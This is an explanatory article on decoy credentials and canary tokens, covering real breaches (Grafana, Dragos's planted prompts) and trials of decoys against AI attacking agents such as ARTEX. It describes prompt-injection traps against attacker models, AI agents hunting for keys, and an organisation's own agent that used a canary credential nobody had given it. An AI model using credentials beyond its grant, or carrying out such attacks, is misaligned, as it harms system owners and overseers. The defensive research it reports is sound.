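### From a copied key to an alert

Many decoys are access keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS. Each key has an identifier and a secret string, and developers often store both in a settings file so that their programs can use storage or AI models. To make a decoy, a defender creates a real key that gives access to nothing useful, either because its account is empty or because a policy blocks every request. The defender then leaves the key where an intruder would look and records its location.

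AWS checks the key on each request and records the attempt even if it refuses it. A monitoring service watches those records and sends the defender an alert. An invented one might contain these details:

```
Time      12 September 2026, 08:14:05 UTC
Decoy     no. 417, planted in the build server's settings file
Address   203.0.113.80
Action    list storage folders (refused)
Client    aws-cli/2.17
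```

The description of the decoy comes from the defender's notes and the rest from AWS, including the intruder's user-agent string in the last line.

Anyone with a valid AWS key can use the GetCallerIdentity request to find out which account the key belongs to, even if the key has no other permissions. Intruders use this request to separate working keys from expired ones. A decoy key passes this test, and the request triggers the alert.

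Copying the key sends no request to AWS, so the defender can't distinguish a stolen decoy that hasn't been used from one that nobody has found. An alert shows when someone used the key, which may be long after the theft. To learn when someone copied it, the defender needs another record, such as the log of the server that held the key.

### Grafana Labs, April 2025

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how a decoy key exposed an attack on the company, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana keeps its code in GitHub repositories, where automated workflows test and publish it. These workflows need passwords and keys, which GitHub stores as "secrets". Grafana had planted decoy AWS keys among the real secrets.

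On 26 April 2025, an intruder exploited a flaw in one workflow and took several secrets. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, a program that finds credentials and tests whether they work. When TruffleHog sent AWS a GetCallerIdentity request with a decoy key, Grafana's security team immediately received an alert in Slack. During the investigation, which ended on 12 May, the intruder deleted their copy of the code, their proposed changes and the records of their workflow runs.

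The alert showed the team where to look. Grafana had planted some decoys across the whole organisation, to show that a repository had leaked, and others in single repositories, to show which one. The team disabled the affected workflows, replaced the exposed credentials and checked its other repositories. It found no changes to code and no access to production systems or customer data. Deleting the GitHub records could not undo the alert, because AWS and the monitoring service had already registered the attempt.

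Grafana says it contained the intrusion within minutes and would have taken longer to detect it without the decoys. That is plausible, but Grafana is probably counting the minutes from the alert, and it doesn't say how long the intruder had held the secrets before testing them. It also reports unauthorised access to secrets in five public repositories, and the investigation took 16 days.

The alert also depended on the type of canary token. According to Grafana, TruffleHog recognises some free tokens without contacting AWS, so those would have produced no alert, but Grafana was paying for a version that TruffleHog did not recognise. An intruder who tried a genuine stolen key first, or who didn't test the keys at all, could also have avoided triggering an alert for a while.

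Employees can also trip decoys. Before Grafana announced that it was planting them, several employees set some off while looking around, and the security team closed those alerts after asking them why. Announcing the decoys reduces such false alarms but may warn a dishonest employee. Grafana also replaces a decoy once it has fired, because a thief may reuse the key or sell it, and a second alert could then come from a different person.

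### The false GrokBot

A decoy server can record the theft of a credential as well as its use. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of such servers that hrbrmstr runs with Glenn Thorpe. The servers offered visitors settings files containing temporary AWS credentials. They gave out new credentials for each theft, so the researchers could match a later alert to the visit in which the thief took those credentials.

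On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from a fake workstation. Ten seconds later, the machine began using them on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to AI models. It sent 19 requests to Nova Micro, the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family, and AWS refused them all. Other machines rented from Google's cloud repeated the pattern over the next five days. The post gives the total number of stolen sets as 53 in its summary and 52 in its main text.

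The visitor posed as a series of well-known AI crawlers. In each run it cycled through 43 to 473 user-agent strings. These included OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and xAI's GrokBot appeared in every run. xAI publishes the IP addresses the real GrokBot uses, and the visitor's GrokBot requests came from other addresses. The visitor requested dozens of files where developers keep credentials, including the settings of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Aider.

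Most of the evidence points to a script, and the crawler names are not evidence that an AI agent was involved. Each run worked through a list of likely file names. The Tokyo machine's requests to Bedrock carried the default user-agent string of the Go programming language. On two days, the first attempt came ten seconds after the theft. There were 19 requests for 17 sets of credentials, close to the one request per set that a simple loop would produce.

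AWS's error messages are another clue, because each one named the policy that had blocked the request, "legacyOwnerAccess-DenyAll". A person or a capable agent who read that name would probably have suspected a trap, but the thefts continued for days. A language model may still have written or started the script, but nothing in the alerts requires one to explain it.

On 3 September, a different operator tried stolen decoys. AWS received 34 requests in one second to check how many emails and text messages the account could send, which suggests the operator was interested in sending spam. The requests came from different IP addresses than the thefts. Without a unique credential for each theft, the researchers would have had little reason to connect the requests to the thefts.

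There is less evidence about the last GrokBot theft, also on 3 September. A machine in Brussels tried a decoy on Nova Micro ten seconds after taking it, but the machine doesn't appear in the decoy servers' logs, which stop about twenty minutes earlier. The delay and the choice of model match the earlier runs, so it was probably the same tool. hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person rented all the machines or several people shared the software.

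The thief's purpose is also uncertain. A refused request to a cheap model is consistent with checking keys before selling them, looking for free use of AI models, or finding out what else the credentials could open.

### Two million prompts with secrets in them

Grafana and hrbrmstr planted decoys on systems they controlled. The industrial security company Dragos put them in prompts and sent them to other companies.

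A developer's prompt often passes through several firms. A router, such as OpenRouter, accepts requests from customers and forwards each to one of many inference providers, which run AI models on their machines for paying customers. A provider may pass the request to someone else. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports a warning from Dragos that every firm along the way can see the whole prompt and response.

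On 19 November, HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that Dragos had put canary tokens in about two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. The decoys included AWS keys for empty accounts, passwords for remote login and unique web links. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). If somebody used a secret, Dragos could look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

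KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, Dragos sent a couple of hundred decoy AWS keys to one provider, and an attacker stole every one. The attacker tested some of the keys within hours, looked for stored files and further secrets, tried to create new users to keep access, and tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock. In total, the decoys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS.

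Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests where they entered the provider's systems. This fits the evidence well, though the provider hasn't publicly confirmed it.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts requested "zero data retention", under which a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Deleting prompts after processing doesn't protect them from an attacker who copies them as they arrive.

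Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. It could observe only its own secrets, but an attacker copying everything would have had no way to exclude the customers' prompts.

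Dragos found some evidence of an AI tool. From 1 November, a small fraction of the attacker's requests to AWS identified their source as ARTEX, a tool that uses a language model to test systems for weaknesses. An attacker has little reason to invent that name, so this one probably did use ARTEX, but only to confirm that keys they already had still worked. The alerts don't show that a model found the keys in the stolen prompts.

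### What use of a secret proves about the reader

An AWS secret is too long to guess, so whoever used a key must have got it from the prompt or from a copy. Dragos also held a copy, so the key could have leaked from its own records. But such a leak would probably have released keys sent to many providers at many times, and it wouldn't easily explain why an attacker had every key sent to one provider during a few short periods.

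Use of the key doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. AWS key identifiers start with recognisable letters, so a program can pick them out of millions of stolen prompts. Use of the key also doesn't prove that a model processed the prompt, as the rejected requests show.

If a prompt has passed through several firms, any of them could have leaked a stolen key. Sending different keys by different routes can narrow down the source. Suppose a researcher sends one batch straight to provider A, a second to A through a router, and a third through the same router to provider B. If somebody uses keys from the first two batches but none from the third, provider A is the likely source. If somebody uses keys from the second and third batches but none from the first, the router is more likely.

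This reasoning fails if the router secretly sends prompts elsewhere. Dragos found one router forwarding some traffic to a marketplace where anyone can resell access to models. The router's operator told Dragos that this has stopped.

To map the routes, Dragos included an image's address in each request and recorded which systems fetched the image. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the next firm's error message in its own, so the resulting errors exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

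Evidence that points to one provider may not show how the leak happened. The provider Together AI later disclosed that somebody had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts and tested the credentials in them, five of which were Dragos's decoys. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had collected the samples in June and July for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code.

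The decoys could show that prompts sent to Together AI had leaked, but only the company's own records could show that the intruder had taken them from a test collection. In the late October breach, by contrast, the rejected requests gave Dragos a clue about where the copying happened. Dragos hasn't said publicly whether Together AI is one of its three breached providers.

Thieves may also have copied prompts without using the keys in them, so Dragos's count of three breached providers is a minimum for the services it tested.

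### Readers who did not break in

Dragos also caught people who could read the prompts without hacking anyone. On the resale marketplace, some sellers with the lowest model prices logged the prompts they received. Somebody using a Mac on a home internet connection in France tried to log in to Dragos's server with passwords from two prompts. The attempts were timed as if a person were typing each one, which is better evidence of a human reader than a burst of requests from a rented server, though a program could imitate the timing.

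Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab it did not name had fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models between July and October, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. Fetching a link is weaker evidence than using a key, because security scanners also fetch links.

One link is harder to explain as an automatic check. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, which strongly suggests that people were discussing it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt. But the link could also have come from a log that kept links and not full prompts.

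### How the companies answered

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after Dragos's report, says the tests found no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company removed three providers and notified every customer who might have been affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model), in some cases as a precaution.

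By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos has not named the three that were breached, and neither company says whether these are the same three. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests regularly and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties.

Together AI apologised, hired outside investigators and made zero retention the default for new accounts. It understands that the stolen samples have been deleted and has found no evidence of other leaks. It was still checking whether the intruder had found any real credentials. Another provider, Novita, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax, the Chinese company that develops them.

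On 24 November, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and automatically visited some of them. Some of the requests were marked for zero retention. MiniMax has switched off this processing for the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. Apart from those visits, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties in the requests it checked.

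Because Dragos did not name the Chinese lab, it isn't certain that MiniMax's notice concerns the fetches Dragos found. If it does, the monitoring system would account for most of them, and the link in the Feishu chat could have come from the system's log. That would not explain why several people opened the link more than three weeks later. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, was more cautious and told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

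### The item, the place and the person

Each decoy credential or link was unique, so its use revealed in every case which item had been stolen, though less consistently where it had leaked from.

| Case | Item identified | Where it leaked from | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana | A decoy key | A workflow, found from where Grafana had planted the key | Not publicly identified |
| False GrokBot | Credentials issued for one theft | A decoy server, except for the unlogged theft on 3 September | An unknown renter of Google machines |
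| Dragos, late October | A key and the prompt that carried it | One provider, probably where requests arrive | An unknown attacker |
| Together AI | Five decoy credentials | A test collection, according to the company | Not publicly identified |
| Marketplace | Passwords from two prompts | A reseller's log | Someone on a home connection in France |
| Chinese AI lab | A link from one prompt | A stored copy of the link | Unnamed people in Beijing and Shanghai |

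A network address can connect several thefts even if it doesn't identify the thief. Secrets that Dragos had sent to two of the breached providers turned up together on one rented server almost immediately. Dragos concludes that one attacker had probably compromised both providers. A buyer of stolen prompts could have produced the same pattern, but only by receiving them from two thieves very quickly.

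The home connection in France came closest to identifying a person. The internet provider could probably identify the customer who had the address at that moment, but would normally tell only the police or a court. That customer might not be the person who typed the passwords.

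## Trials of decoy credentials against AI attackers

Grafana and Dragos detected real intruders with decoy keys, but those cases are little evidence of how a language model behaves when it finds one. Researchers have studied whether decoys built for human intruders also catch AI agents by having agents attack test systems that contain them.

The first traps for AI attackers relied heavily on prompt injection. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov put instructions addressed to language models on decoy remote-login servers for about three months. Of 8,130,731 interactions, they identified eight as possible AI agents, and one of those paused so long between commands that a person was probably typing. Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), waits until an attacker breaks into a decoy service, then feeds the attacker's model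 instructions that stall it or turn it against its owner's computer. It was more than 95% effective against models of that year. CHeaT, the tool described in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), relied less on injection. It plants honeytokens and other traps designed for language models, and it protected all 11 practice machines in its trial. Developers have since trained models and built harnesses to resist injections, as Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Say Shibboleth*, so ordinary bait such as a key in a settings file has become more important.

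### Suspecting a trap and attacking it anyway

Thinkst, which sells some decoys and gives others away, argues in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) that AI attackers are at least as vulnerable to decoys as people are, because agents pursue their objectives so doggedly.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares how often AI models and human attackers take planted bait. Prinos, Brush and Denton gave 21 models 174 samples of what an attacker might see while exploring a system, such as file listings and web requests, and recorded which items the models chose to attack. The models took the bait 78.5% of the time. In an earlier study, 47 people who test security by attacking systems took it 37% of the time.

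Many models recognised the traps, but a model that identified a trap in its reasoning still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and fell for 68%.

However, choosing an item in a questionnaire carries no risk, whereas an agent in a real attack could lose its access. The models may also have been more willing than people to mark items of any kind. They picked out 77.6% of the genuine weaknesses, compared with 44% for the human testers, so part of the difference in the trap figures may be unrelated to decoys.

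The study also tested whether decoys draw attackers away from real targets. Decoys reduced people's attacks on genuine weaknesses by 22% but had no statistically significant effect on the models. If live agents behave the same way, a decoy can reveal an AI attacker without drawing it away from real targets.

### A decoy beside the weakness, and one in its place

Ghifiardi (2026) used live agents in *Optional Traps* and included a comparison rare in this field, with a system that had the same repairs but no decoys. The target was an imitation service holding invented records. A client with the right key could export all the records, and a debugging page deliberately left open revealed the key.

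In the first trial, Ghifiardi left that weakness open and put decoys beside it. The decoys included a backup file containing a canary key and an outdated internal interface mentioned in the site's robots.txt file. In a second version of the trial, the interface led to an endless series of pages. In both versions, the attacker, a model with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored the decoys, read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests.

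The two sessions used the same random seed and the same number of requests and tokens, so they amount to little more than one observation. They still show that an agent with a working route to its goal may never look at a decoy.

Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put the decoy on the debugging page itself. A smaller model, with four billion parameters, attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

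| Version | What the debugging page returned | Attacks that exported the records | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repaired, with a decoy | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the third version, if a client used the canary key, the service refused all requests from that client for the next 15 minutes. The one attacker that wasn't blocked had read the page but tried a credential the service didn't recognise, then ran out of turns.

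The attacks came in matched sets, with the same task and random seed for each version. If the protection made no difference, a pair in which only one attack succeeded would be equally likely to favour either version. The chance of all 20 pairs going the same way would be

2 × (1/2)^20 ≈ 0.0000019

so the protection clearly worked. But the repair accounts for all of it, because the repaired service was just as safe without the decoy. The decoy's contribution was to reveal the attacker.

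This comparison could not have shown that decoys prevent successful attacks, even if they do. The service had only one weakness, and once Ghifiardi had repaired it, there was no successful attack left for the decoy to prevent. Real systems contain weaknesses that their owners don't know about, so a better test of prevention would leave a second weakness open and measure whether the decoy exposed the attacker before the attacker found that weakness.

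Ghifiardi told the agent where to look and which address exported the records, so the 95% detection rate reflects whether an agent would use a planted key rather than whether it would find one. With only 20 sessions, the true rate for this model and task could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. Larger models might behave differently.

### From an alert to a refusal

An alert can stop an attack only if someone or something acts on it before the attacker finishes. Ghifiardi tested this step separately on Google's cloud, using a test program in place of an attacker. A service first accepted the program's valid key. The program then logged in to a decoy server running OpenCanary, free software from Thinkst. The resulting alert made the service cut the program off, refusing its valid key within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. Meanwhile, the service answered all 100 requests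 from a legitimate client.

In this test, the alert ended access that the attacker really had, which the comparison of the three versions could not show. But Ghifiardi fixed the order of the steps in advance, so the result shows how quickly a service can respond, not how likely an AI agent is to touch a decoy before reaching the real records.

On 14 November, Ghifiardi also ran small teams of agents against the service. In one trial, three of the five attacking agents used the canary key and lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after the service issued the bait. Each agent had its own identity, so the other two kept their access. Cutting off agents individually protects legitimate clients, but it may leave the rest of an attacking team active. No agent exported any real records, but the decoy wasn't the only reason, since all 90 export requests in that trial went to an address that didn't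 exist.

### Fifty-nine runs of ARTEX

ARTEX, the AI tool that appeared in Dragos's alerts, gives a team of agents a goal and lets them work out how to reach it. Criminals and spies were using it by late August 2026, within about two months of its release. Its developer withdrew it in October, but modified copies are still circulating.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of one such copy, with six models. Tracebit sells canaries, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It built a replica of a company's AWS account to measure whether a technique stops an agent or only slows it down. The agents started there with limited permissions, and their goals were to gain more powerful ones or reach protected data.

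| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached a goal | Median time to first goal, in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

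The agents touched a canary in every run, usually within five minutes, whereas the agent in Ghifiardi's first trial touched no decoys. The difference is most likely due to how widely the agents searched. Ghifiardi's agent needed six requests, while ARTEX tries to test everything it can find.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of the items in a system are decoys and an agent examines items at random. The chance that it misses every decoy is

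0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

after six items, and

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

after 60. Real agents don't choose at random, but an agent that searches widely is still much more likely to set off an alert than one that already knows where to go. The result also depends on how many decoys the defender plants, and Tracebit designed both the account and the traps. Attackers can also learn to recognise and avoid some decoys, as Pasquini and colleagues note, so these detection rates may not last.

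The alerts did not stop ARTEX, which reached a goal in 11 of the 59 runs. In Tracebit's baseline, which had no canaries, agents reached a goal in 58 of 60 runs. The drop doesn't show what canaries achieve on their own, because Tracebit had also added nine traps, which it calls Context Bombs, to the later runs. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, these waste an AI attacker's time or steer it away from real targets, while canaries raise the alarm. One was a fake security report that listed genuinely vulnerable resources and described them as honeypots.

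Canaries can give a defender time to respond. In a separate run with GLM-5.3, the agents first touched a canary after 5 minutes 24 seconds and reached a goal after 54 minutes 18 seconds. The traps probably lengthened that gap of almost 49 minutes. In one real intrusion that Google investigated, an attacker using this kind of tool took only 15 minutes to get from a first stolen account to deep access. An alert after five minutes would have left ten minutes to respond. That is plenty for an automatic cut-off like Ghifiardi's, but not much for a person who has to notice the alert and work out what it means.

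A canary alert is also easier to interpret than ordinary records of an attack. In another intrusion, one ARTEX agent generated 240 log entries while trying to take control of a server through its database. A security team would have had to pick these out from the other log entries, whereas a canary alert identifies the account that touched the decoy.

### Sending the attacker to a copy

A defender can answer a detected attacker's requests from a harmless environment instead of refusing them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on web applications with known vulnerabilities. Before each attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent read the application's code and listed likely targets, and a second used that list to design fake pages, false hints and honeytokens. The planning typically cost about two dollars and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

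A router, a fixed program that did not call a language model, then checked every request. It treated any visitor that used a honeytoken, opened a fake page or sent an apparent attack to one of the listed places as a confirmed attacker. It sent that request and all later ones from the visitor to an isolated copy of the application, which had its own storage and a false secret.

The table gives the number of tasks in which an attack succeeded. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

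| Attacker and tasks | Real application, no defence | Real application, with defence | Copy only, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy to which the defence had diverted them. The zeros are less certain than they look, because the researchers ran each task only once per version, and only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs in the second row were valid. That row is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The first row is a weaker test than the others because Roh and colleagues developed the defence using those tasks and that attacker.

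Fake pages and other decoys identified the attacker in 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs. In the other 28, the router recognised an attack on one of the places the planning agent had listed. The decoys mattered most when the plan omitted the vulnerable part of the application. Only 22 of the 39 plans for the original tasks included it. An attacker that went straight to an unlisted weakness would have reached the real application. ARTEX didn't do so in these runs because it explored widely and usually revealed itself within about six requests.

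Detection wasn't always so quick. In one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before it opened a decoy. In two others, it sent several attack requests to the real application before the router confirmed the detection, though none succeeded.

Roh and colleagues did not test a version that simply blocked confirmed attackers. With the same detection, blocking would presumably have protected the real application just as well. A copy may have other advantages, because the defender can watch how the attack works and the attacker may leave with false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those it had not carried out a successful attack. These figures include a second version of the defence, in which a model added new decoys during the attack, but which did not perform significantly better than the first.

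Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in its 80 defended runs, although it had fallen for most of the traps in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire. These results are compatible because attacking a suspicious item is different from reporting its contents as true, and because Roh and colleagues had told their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

Other recent systems leave the real weakness exposed and try to lure agents away from it. Roh and colleagues cite mixed results for these systems. AgentTrap, which places decoys next to the real weakness, reduced successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare, which leads the agent into a whole decoy computer, had no reported successful attacks on the real target in 15 tasks. Decoys can therefore distract some AI attackers, but relying on them is much riskier than repairing the weakness.

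### Scanners and an organisation's own agents

Automated software can set off a decoy while doing legitimate work. Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms by sending a harmless crawler to the application in 117 defended runs. The router never confirmed the crawler as an attacker, but it marked it as suspicious twice, both times on an application whose broken links produced a burst of errors.

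That is encouraging for simple crawlers, but this one only followed links and did not log in, search or upload files. The result also does not cover the security scanners that many companies run on their own systems. These scanners request hidden pages and imitate known attacks, so the router would probably mistake them for attackers. A company can avoid this by listing its scanners as exceptions.

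Exceptions are harder to justify for a company's AI agents, because an agent with legitimate access can still go wrong. In one trial by Ghifiardi's team, an agent with an ordinary task already had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page anyway, chose the canary key it found there and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent using a different model saw the bait and left it alone. Two small trials can't show how common the mistake is.

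Even a rare mistake could produce most of the alerts on a busy service. Suppose a service handles 100,000 agent sessions, 20 of which are attacks, and its decoy catches 19 of them. If one legitimate session in 1,000 also uses the decoy, there will be about 100 false alarms, and the probability that an alert points to an attacker is only

19 / (19 + 100) ≈ 0.16

Whether these are false alarms depends on what the defender wants to detect. Ghifiardi's agent was not an intruder, but it used a credential that nobody had given it. Some defenders want to catch that behavior, and Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes using decoys to help detect and stop agents that exceed their assigned scope.

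The right response to an alert therefore depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible measures, such as the 15-minute cut-off. A mistake would be harder to notice in Roh and colleagues' system, because the router never returns a visitor to the real application. If the router wrongly confirmed a customer as an attacker, the customer could place an order on the copy, and the shop would never receive it.
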